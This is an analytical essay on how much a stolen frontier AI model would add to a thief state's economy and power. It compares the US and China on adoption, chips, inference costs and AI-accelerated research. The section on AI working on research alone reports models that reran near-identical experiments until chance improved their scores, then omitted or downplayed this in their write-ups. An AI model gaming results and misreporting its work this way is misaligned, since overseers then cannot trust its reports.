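Part of the apparent rise in American firms' use of AI since November 2025 comes from a change in the Census Bureau's question. The Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function, such as accounting or marketing (Federal Reserve, 2026). Use was already growing before the change. Allen calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

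A more serious problem for assessing national power is that all these surveys ask whether people or firms use AI but ask little about how much they use it. Comin and Mestieri found that intensity of use mattered most for income.

Computing power is indirect evidence of how intensively a country uses AI, because heavy use of AI agents requires a lot of it. China could have as many users as the United States in proportion to its population, but it could not give each of them nearly as much computing power. This suggests that AI use in China is widespread but fairly light, though that is only an inference. Data on how much AI work firms in each industry do would be much better evidence.

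### China's plan to put AI to work

The Chinese government has made the spread of AI an explicit goal, which is evidence against the view that it cares only about invention. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan's targets are more than 70% penetration for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

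These targets are easier to meet than they look. A phone with a built-in assistant could count as a smart device, so much of the progress might come from people replacing their old phones. Seow's question of who decides that a technology has spread also applies to official progress reports. A plan like this can still do good if it leads local governments to pay for training or opens public services to AI suppliers.

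China's case is strongest in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in the United States. China also has roughly eight times as many manufacturing workers, so the two countries installed similar numbers per worker. That is still impressive for a much poorer country, and it is evidence against the view that China is generally unable to spread technology. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and do not use modern AI, so Chinese factories' skill at adopting machines may not carry over to AI.

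AI companies in the two countries also specialise in different fields. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises an August 2026 RAND study of AI developers. Only about a fifth of the developers in either country build general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, and most of the rest make products for particular tasks and industries. American developers concentrate more on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers are more common in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

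The study is a useful corrective to comparisons of a few famous companies. But it covers developers, so it shows what they are trying to sell, not how many factories have bought it or become more productive as a result. It does suggest that China has many engineers who know both AI and a particular industry, the people who matter most in Ding's theory.

Public opinion may also help China. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. People who expect to benefit are less likely to resist a new system at work or campaign against a data centre.

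Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run, because it had more electricity, more researchers and a more coordinated effort to use AI throughout the economy. By November 2026 he was less sure. The gap in computing power had kept growing, Chinese consumers were spending little, and technology entrepreneurs still feared the government, which had turned on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. Weak demand can slow diffusion, because a firm that cannot sell more of its product has less reason to reorganise production. Wang still sees great energy among American businesses looking for new ways to apply AI.

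### Chinese models outside China

Lohn thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. American companies want to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, hoping to replace large parts of the workforce and eventually build AI that improves itself. Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. Lohn says the United States once led in open-weight models too but has lost that lead to China.

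Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Google's models came second with 83,000. A modified version may have thousands of users or none, so these numbers measure developers' interest more than public use.

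American companies are adopting Chinese models too. In a report of November 20, 2026, covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among them. The models work well, and they are cheap and easy to customise. Lohn adds that a company can run them on its own servers and so avoid sending sensitive data to an American AI developer. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. The American share of computing power therefore differs from the share used to run American models.

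It is less clear how much this helps China. Its developers gain experience and influence, and they take customers from American competitors, which is the kind of loss that leading-sector theory emphasises. But the productivity gains go to whoever uses the models, so a Chinese model that makes an American company more efficient adds to American growth. Qwen's popularity in Africa or California therefore does not show that China has overcome a diffusion deficit at home.

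The influence may not last either. In Munga's example, the Ugandan developer of a language model called Sunflower built it on Qwen but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, because Gemma's smaller models needed less computing power and could run on phones. The House chairs, however, warn that removing Chinese models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Both accounts are plausible, since starting a new project with a different model is much easier than replacing one that a company has already built into its systems.

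China's emphasis on reach may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a deliberate strategy. A developer that cannot carry out the largest training runs has good reason to compete on price and openness instead. If Chinese companies had as many chips as their American competitors, some of them would probably also try to build the most capable model.

### Weaknesses on the American side

The United States has a head start in models and chips, but according to diffusion theory, its advantage also depends on whether ordinary firms will have people who can apply them. National Student Clearinghouse data released in October 2026 are discouraging. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in a year. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. Press reports link the fall to AI and to a shortage of jobs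 for new programmers.

Enrolment had grown very fast before that, so the fall does not by itself mean that the country trains too few engineers. Employment has also held up better than the headlines suggest. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Experienced developers may be in demand while beginners struggle to find work, which would still be a problem in the long run because fewer beginners would gain experience.

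About 37% of the world's leading AI researchers work in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones, according to an estimate Patterson and Mallaby discuss in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the past decade's trend continues, leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. Patterson thinks it is too early to assume that the United States will gain most from AI economically, or even that it will continue to lead in building it.

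The projection is uncertain because a ten-year trend can change quickly. Wang notes that American companies still attract many Chinese researchers with high salaries and better access to computing power. Ding's argument also implies that such counts matter less than most commentators think, as in the case of Germany's chemists. By that reasoning, Americans should worry more about enrolment in ordinary computing courses than about the nationality of the most cited scientists.

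Whether the fall in enrolment does damage depends on how AI develops. If the tools become easy enough for nurses and accountants to adapt without help, the country will need fewer people with computing degrees. If firms still need engineers to connect AI to their records and machines, a shortage should begin to show around 2030, when the students who started in 2026 graduate.

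## What a stolen model would add to a national economy

A stolen model adds to a country's output only when people use it in their work. The thief needs enough chips to run it, engineers who can serve it to many users at once, products that suit each industry, and firms that reorganise around it. Losses at these stages multiply together, so a thief that does fairly badly at several of them gains very little.

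### From the weights to the statistics

The number of tasks the model can do depends on both the number of chips and the skill of the engineers who run them. A leading model is too large for one chip, so software has to divide each calculation among several. The software also has to process many users' requests together. Suppose the thief's software gets half as much work out of each chip as the developer's does. If the thief also has half as many chips, it can do only a quarter as many tasks. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it could not tolerate much waste.

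A stolen model's usefulness also depends on the kind of work a country does. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American research organisation, reports that AI use in the United States is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food services. A country where many people work on building sites and in kitchens would have fewer uses for a stolen model than one where many work in offices, even if its engineers were equally good.

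Firms then have to change how they work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to improve logistics and stock control. It finds little sign that firms have reached a similar stage with AI.

In July 2026 Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described three groups of firms to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Most had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had become less productive because they had hired people to explore AI before knowing how to use it. Perhaps 10% had learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman thinks the United States uses only a small part of what existing models can do. If so, a country that already has a good model probably leaves much of its ability unused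 too, and its firms need other things more than a better, stolen model. Stolen weights would mainly save money on access to AI, but *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, argues that the gains depend on workers and their organisations, not on the access budget.

Finally, the gain has to reach measured output. A worker who finishes a report an hour early adds to GDP only if somebody puts the hour to use. Overall productivity is hard to measure even in a large economy. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck reports that American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. If a theft added a tenth of a percent to output, the effect would be too small to detect in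 such data.

### How fast the copy ages

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better methods make models about three times more efficient each year. On that estimate, a new model could do the same work as a stolen one with a third of the computing power after one year and a ninth after two.

The effect on output depends on how much more a newer model helps a worker than an older one. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured this in an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 randomly assigned models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. A task that took 100 minutes with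 a stolen model would therefore take about 92 minutes with a model released a year later.

A stolen model can stay useful for ordinary work long after it has stopped being an advantage. For China, the advantage would last roughly six to nine months, the length of the American lead. Few firms can reorganise their work around a model that quickly, but those that took longer could keep the new arrangements when they moved to a later model.

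Merali also found that the gains were much smaller, and statistically uncertain, on tasks that required several steps with other software. But participants could use only a simple chatbot, so the experiment probably understates what today's AI agents can do. Newer models produced better work on their own, but people did not produce better work with newer models than with older ones. Merali infers that users stop once the result is good enough. If so, a thief would gain more from a superior model by letting it work alone, which takes more computing power.

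### Ord's argument about running costs

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that stolen weights matter less when running a model is expensive. Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. A thief avoids the cost of training but has to pay for the longer computation every time. If each task takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

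An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rough comparison of the two costs. In simplified form, total computing is

N × D + d × N × I

where N is the size of the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, d is the number of answers it gives and I is the number of tokens per answer. With 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, the cost of running the model catches up with the cost of training it after 10 billion answers. That is 100 answers each for 100 million workers. At that point, a thief that matched this use would have saved half of the total cost. If every answer took 100 times as many tokens, the same 10 billion answers would cost 100 times as much as training, and the theft would save only about 1%.

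The earlier version also notes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling by about a factor of four each year. Stealing an old model therefore saves a thief less money each year.

Ord concludes that heavy running costs would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He assumes that the computing power used for training levels off at about the level of GPT-5, while the amount used for each task grows a hundredfold. If better training still accounts for much of the progress, a thief would gain more from the weights alone.

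Developers may also use the extra computing during training. They can let a model think for a long time, then train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process. Ord thinks this might greatly speed up AI progress or might stall early. If it worked, the finished weights would be very capable and need little computing to run, so they would be more valuable to steal.

Another limit is that extra computing eventually stops helping. Ord says that getting past such plateaus takes substantial research and engineering, so a thief cannot make a weak model strong just by running it for longer. A stolen model could therefore still be valuable if its developer has already trained it to use long computations well.

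Not every task needs the extra computing. If 1% of tasks need 100 times the usual amount and the rest need the usual amount, average use roughly doubles, and the same chips can do about half as many tasks. Ord's figure of 1% applies when every task needs the longer computation.

His most important caveat is about thieves who want only a few answers. Someone looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon does not need to serve millions of users and can use a lot of computing on a handful of questions. Expensive inference barely protects against this and may even increase the danger, because more models become capable enough when run for long enough.

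### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. It estimates the gain in productivity as

gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × cost saving × adoption

Adoption here means the share of the affected work that people do with AI. Suppose AI affects tasks worth 20% of GDP, the best model cuts their cost by 25%, and adoption in the leading country is 30%. The leader gains 20% × 25% × 30%, or 1.5% of GDP. A country that steals the same model but has only 10% adoption gains 0.5%.

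Most plausible thieves already have a model. If the thief's own model saves 20% of the time spent on a task, its economy was already gaining 0.4%, so the theft adds 0.1 percentage points. Merali's results suggest that this difference between the models is realistic. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 with the thief's model, and nine months of progress at 8% a year would reduce that to about 75.

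The next table converts these gains to Beckley's index (GDP times GDP per person), assuming that GDP rises in line with productivity and population stays the same.

| Case | Gain in GDP | Gain in Beckley's index |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Thief with the stolen model | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Thief with its own model | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Added by the theft if the thief had its own model | 0.1% | 0.2% |

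Suppose the thief's GDP starts at 65% of the leader's, which is Ding's figure for China and the United States. After both countries adopt AI, the thief's GDP falls to 64.30% of the leader's without the theft and 64.36% with it. The ratio falls in both cases because the difference in adoption affects it far more than the difference between the models does.

The thief could also get the same 0.5% by raising adoption of its own model from 10% to 12.5%. If its GDP were $20 trillion, the theft would be worth about $20 billion a year, or $15 billion over nine months. That would be an excellent return for a spy agency, but it would hardly affect the balance of power.

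The result depends heavily on how good the thief's own model is and how widely its firms use AI. The table shows how much the theft adds to GDP under other assumptions.

| Saving from the thief's own model | 10% adoption | 30% adoption | 50% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 24% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

A theft matters most for a country that is very good at using AI but has no good model (the top right of the table). Such a country is hard to find, because it could also buy access to a model or download an open-weight one.

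### A limit on chips

The example so far assumes that the thief has enough chips. Suppose instead that its chips could run its own model for 20% of the affected work, twice the share its firms currently use it for, and that the stolen model needs four times as much computing per task. The thief could then move only a third of its AI work to the stolen model, and the theft would add 0.03 points instead of 0.1. If the stolen model needed 100 times as much computing, as in Ord's argument, the thief could move only about a hundredth of the work, which would add 0.001 points.

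A chip shortage can also make theft more valuable. Suppose the thief already needs all its chips to run its own model at 10% adoption, and its firms want to use AI more. A stolen model that needed half as much computing per task would let adoption double to 20%. The thief would gain 1.0% instead of 0.4%, so the theft would add 0.6 percentage points, six times as much as in the original example.

This possibility matters for China because chips are its scarcest resource. If efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate Carollo and colleagues cite, nine months of progress would cut the computing needed for a given result by more than half. But developers often use such improvements to build more capable models, which can cost more to run than the ones they replace. For a country short of chips, an efficient mid-sized model might be a better target than the most powerful one.

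### What the leader could lose

A theft can also change relative power by hurting the leader. Suppose the leader's GDP is $30 trillion and its AI developers earn $30 billion a year from foreign customers after running costs. If competition from the stolen model cost them a third of that, the country would lose $10 billion a year, or 0.03% of GDP. Its score on Beckley's index would fall by about 0.07%. The thief's GDP relative to the leader's would rise by about 0.13%, instead of the 0.1% from its own gain alone.

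The $10 billion leaves out lost sales at home, because that money stays with the leader's own customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, similarly says that the productivity gains may go to AI's customers instead of the companies that supply it. In the example, the leader's users gain $450 billion a year, 45 times what its developers lose abroad.

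A delay to the next model would cost the leader more. By Merali's estimate, a three-month delay would leave workers about 2% slower at each task than they would otherwise have been. With 30% adoption, that would cost the leader about 0.1% of GDP, or nearly $30 billion at an annual rate, for as long as the delay lasted. The loss from slower progress is largest in the country that uses AI most. Lower prices would raise adoption at home, however, and two extra percentage points would make up for the delay. It is therefore unclear whether a single theft would leave the leader's economy worse off, though repeated thefts that discouraged investment probably would.

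### How the inputs compare with published estimates

Economists use much the same formula to forecast AI's effect on productivity. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which MIT's Stone Center updated in November 2026, compares three studies. The newest is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic. It presents three scenarios and assigns them no probabilities.

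| Estimate | Share of tasks affected | Adoption | Cost saving | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% by 2030 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% over ten years |
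| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Leader in the worked example | 20% | 30% | 25% | 1.5% |

The definitions differ slightly between studies. All three multiply the result by labour's share of costs, between 53.5% and 60%, because they count only savings on labour. The worked example omits this step. Including it would reduce the leader's gain to about 0.8%, not far above Daron Acemoglu's estimate, and the gain from the theft to about 0.05 points. The example's inputs are therefore at the cautious end of the range, but its simpler formula makes the gains look larger.

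In December 2025, Merali used a formula like Acemoglu's but allowed models to keep improving, and estimated a gain of about 20% over ten years. Institutional forecasts vary nearly as much. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, while Anthropic estimated 1.1 points in November 2025. Anthropic also estimated the effect on labour productivity at 1.8 points a year, then lowered that to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026.

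The evidence so far mostly points to AI having a small economic effect. The most encouraging evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarised by the think tank ITIF. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity between 2018 and 2024. But the hiring may not have caused the growth, since well-run firms may both hire more AI specialists and grow faster. Most of that period also came before ChatGPT.

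In July, Furman roughly estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, May 2026) finds that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that this explains little of the national improvement. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects so far and trace the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

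Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) reach a higher figure in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, crediting software and software research with half of the 2% average yearly growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Software includes much besides AI, so this is better seen as an upper limit on AI's direct contribution than as an estimate.

Furman's half a percentage point matches the worked example's result for 10% adoption, the thief's level. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers were using generative AI in August 2025, but that figure includes occasional users, while the formula uses the share of work that people do with AI. The United States has therefore probably not yet reached the 30% adoption that the example assumes for the leader.

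Theft would matter much more in the extreme scenario, whose inputs imply that AI affects labour worth 30% of GDP. If the stolen model saved 55% of that labour, the thief's own model saved 40%, and the thief matched the scenario's 60% adoption, the theft would add 2.7 points to GDP and raise Beckley's index by about 5%. With 10% adoption, it would add 0.45 points. Even in this scenario, the gain depends mostly on wide use, and a country at 60% adoption would need a very large number of chips.

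### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is based on Hulten's theorem. When productivity changes slightly in an efficient economy, the percentage change in total output equals the percentage change in productivity multiplied by the share of spending it applies to. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

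The theorem is unreliable for large changes because the cost shares change too. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for 20% of costs five times as productive, a gain of 400%. Multiplying 20% by 400% suggests an 80% rise in output. But if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, total costs fall only from 100 to 84, and output rises by 19%. Even if the affected tasks became free, output could rise by no more than 25%, because the other 80% of the work would still cost the same. The worked example avoids most of this error by using the cost saving, which here gives 16%, slightly below the correct 19%.

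Economists use the term "bottlenecks" for tasks that AI cannot improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes the economist Charles Jones's argument that bottlenecks can also limit AI's effect on research. Korinek and colleagues allow for bottlenecks by assuming that people can only partly replace one kind of task with another. In their substantial scenario, this assumption lowers the estimated gain from 3.2% to 2.9%. It matters much more when AI makes some work extremely cheap.

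The formula also leaves out investment. When AI makes capital more useful, firms buy more of it, and output rises further. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, but total factor productivity is only about 3% higher. If the same ratio held in the worked example, the leader's 1.5% gain would become about 4%. A thief that could not buy chips would miss much of this extra growth, so the example may understate how far the leader would pull ahead.

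Hulten's theorem also assumes that markets work well. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows how, when prices adjust slowly and firms go bankrupt, trouble in one industry can reduce national output by far more than the industry's share of it would suggest, as some shortages did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A stolen model that eased a serious bottleneck, such as a shortage of engineers who can write industrial software, could therefore be worth more than the formula suggests. It could be worth less in an economy where the government protects inefficient firms.

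The formula also does not capture new inventions or faster research. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. However, their model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, and they consider this part of their estimate a likely lower bound.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but doubt that the economy will. Explosive economic growth would require all five of the conditions they list: AI automates work quickly across the whole economy; people keep spending heavily on what it automates; there are buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it; AI-driven cyberattacks leave the economy largely unharmed; and automated research makes technology advance explosively. They consider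 growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% would double an economy in 15 years. At that rate, a few months' access to a better model would be worth more than it is today, but still much less than wide use of AI.

### Is American policy too concerned with leaks?

In his reply to reviewers in the 2025 roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Ding blamed leading-sector theory for making American policymakers "fixated" on leaks to China. He thinks the United States can harm itself by trying too hard to keep others out.

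The worked example supports him on the economy. The theft raises the thief's GDP by 0.1%. The leader could raise its own GDP by the same percentage by increasing AI adoption from 30% to 32%. If security rules made AI so awkward to use domestically that adoption fell by two percentage points, the leader would lose 0.1% of its GDP.

People who put security first can accept all of this and still disagree with Ding, because they worry mainly about what a thief could do with a few thousand chips. Ord makes this point most clearly in his caveat about weapons, though he otherwise argues that expensive inference makes model weights less worth stealing. A measure based on GDP would count a model's help with one successful attack as almost nothing, however much damage the attack did.

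Protecting weights also need not slow diffusion, because customers could still use the model through the developer's service without holding a copy. If protection cost the leader $3 billion a year, that would be 0.01% of a $30 trillion GDP, so the country could pay for it and for training engineers. Even a small chance that the extreme scenario is right might justify spending on protection, since a theft in that scenario could be worth many times more than in the example.

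Ding's criticism is strongest against measures that keep useful people or products out, such as turning away Chinese students. It is much weaker against locks, background checks and better computer security at the companies that hold the weights. These measures protect the model with little burden on the firms that use it, so the United States can adopt them even if Ding is right about where national power comes from.

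## How a stolen model could shift power without wide economic use

The economic estimates so far assume that a country gains from AI when millions of people use it at work. A state could also gain from a stolen model with far fewer users, if a laboratory used it to build better models or an intelligence agency used it in cyber operations. AI might also do the engineering and management that wide use requires, so a shortage of skilled people would no longer limit the state that stole it. If any of these effects is large enough, diffusion theory will poorly predict the effects of a theft.

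### A model that helps build the next one

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. A state that stole such a model could use it the same way in one laboratory. If each model helped to build a better one, a single theft could lead to a long series of gains, even if the state's factories and colleges were weak.

Using a stolen model to develop better ones would overturn the diffusion view only if four conditions held. AI would have to do much of the research, and the thief would need enough computing power for the experiments. The victim would have to lose its lead even though it still had the same model. The better models would also have to make the state more powerful before its economy used them widely.

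The most detailed evidence on how much AI already contributes to research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on its models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about four fifths of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

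According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the unreleased models.

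Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks knowledge of its methods would be valuable to a competitor even without the weights.

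A model stolen as early as the summer might have given the thief a useful research assistant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

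As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because progress comes partly from better methods and partly from using more computing power in training. If each normally accounts for half of progress and only the methods improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

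Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of research depends on the square root of each, so tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the figure to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain.

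### What happens when AI works on research alone

Direct tests have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

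On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the human technique still could not fully match it, so the difficulty was in implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

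The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a similar finding in their newsletter article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

These tests do not contradict METR, because a model can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The tests covered only three research problems in total, and Anthropic's unreleased models may well be better. But given the misleading write-ups, a laboratory needs people who can recognise a worthless result, so a stolen model would help most where good researchers already work, as Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity implies.

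The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI will soon no longer need those people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

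METR's report was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extrapolate from recent data on one company. Even the group's most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. A miss that large is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt that the group can date the next step to within a few months.

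Lifland and colleagues warn that if developers train such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too. With the recipe and enough chips, China's laboratories could train new models of their own, which they could not do with the weights alone.

### What a thief with fewer chips would gain

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments did more of the work than METR's figure suggests. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more computing power as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

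speed of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, L would have to rise 5.3 times. If C rises by the same factor as L, a rise of 2.5 times in each is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

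A thief would have to find the chips whether or not we credit AI when a company buys more of them because AI has made them worth buying.

The formula also gives a rough idea of a theft's effect. Suppose the leading laboratory's model makes its researchers ten times as productive (Cotra's figure), and the thief's own model makes an equally good team five times as productive. Suppose also that the thief has a seventh of the leader's research computing power, in line with the gap between China and the United States.

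| Laboratory | Labour | Research computing power | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without AI | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Leader with its model | 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Thief with its own model | 5 | 1/7 | 1.0 |
| Thief with the stolen model | 10 | 1/7 | 1.5 |
| Thief with the stolen model and more chips | 10 | 1/3 | 2.2 |

The theft makes the thief's research almost 50% faster, a far larger effect than the 0.1% that a theft added to GDP in the earlier worked example. But the thief still does research at only about 40% of the leader's speed, so it catches up when it copies the model and then starts to fall behind again.

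These figures overstate the thief's position in one respect, because AI researchers need chips too. If the thief could run only a seventh as much AI labour as the leader, its progress would also be a seventh as fast. On the other hand, American companies compete and divide their country's computing power, while a determined government could pool its own. If three American laboratories each had a third of the American total and the thief's government pooled everything it had, the thief would progress about two thirds as fast as each of them.

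The formula supports only tentative conclusions. It implies that China should be falling steadily behind, but China's models have stayed within months of America's. It leaves out a follower's ability to read published research, hire people and learn from the leader's products. Distillation is the closest parallel so far to using a stolen model to help build its successor, and according to CNAS it helped China follow faster but did not put it ahead.

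A thief could overtake the leader if the leader paused. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. If one laboratory paused alone, a thief with a copy of its best model could carry on from the same point, while a rival without the copy would first have to catch up. Good security therefore makes it safer for a leader to slow down, which is a reason to protect weights regardless of what a theft would add to anyone's GDP.

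### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A better model in a laboratory does not by itself make a state powerful. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) asks whether the leading country could grow so fast after AGI that it produced more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. The essay, published by Forethought, is openly speculative, and Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this outcome.

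The argument depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If both grow at a steady 3%, the leader is always 3% larger. Now suppose that each country's output doubles every time the years left until it reaches a certain point on the path halve. Ten years before the leader reaches that point, it is 10% larger than the follower. One year before, it is twice as large. A hundredth of a year before, it is 101 times as large and produces 99% of their combined output.

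No real economy could follow that path to the end, because it would run out of energy and materials. But the example shows how a short lead could become decisive if growth accelerated for long enough, and why theft might matter. If stealing technology cut the follower's delay from a year to a month, the leader would be only 8% larger than the follower one year before the date, instead of twice as large.

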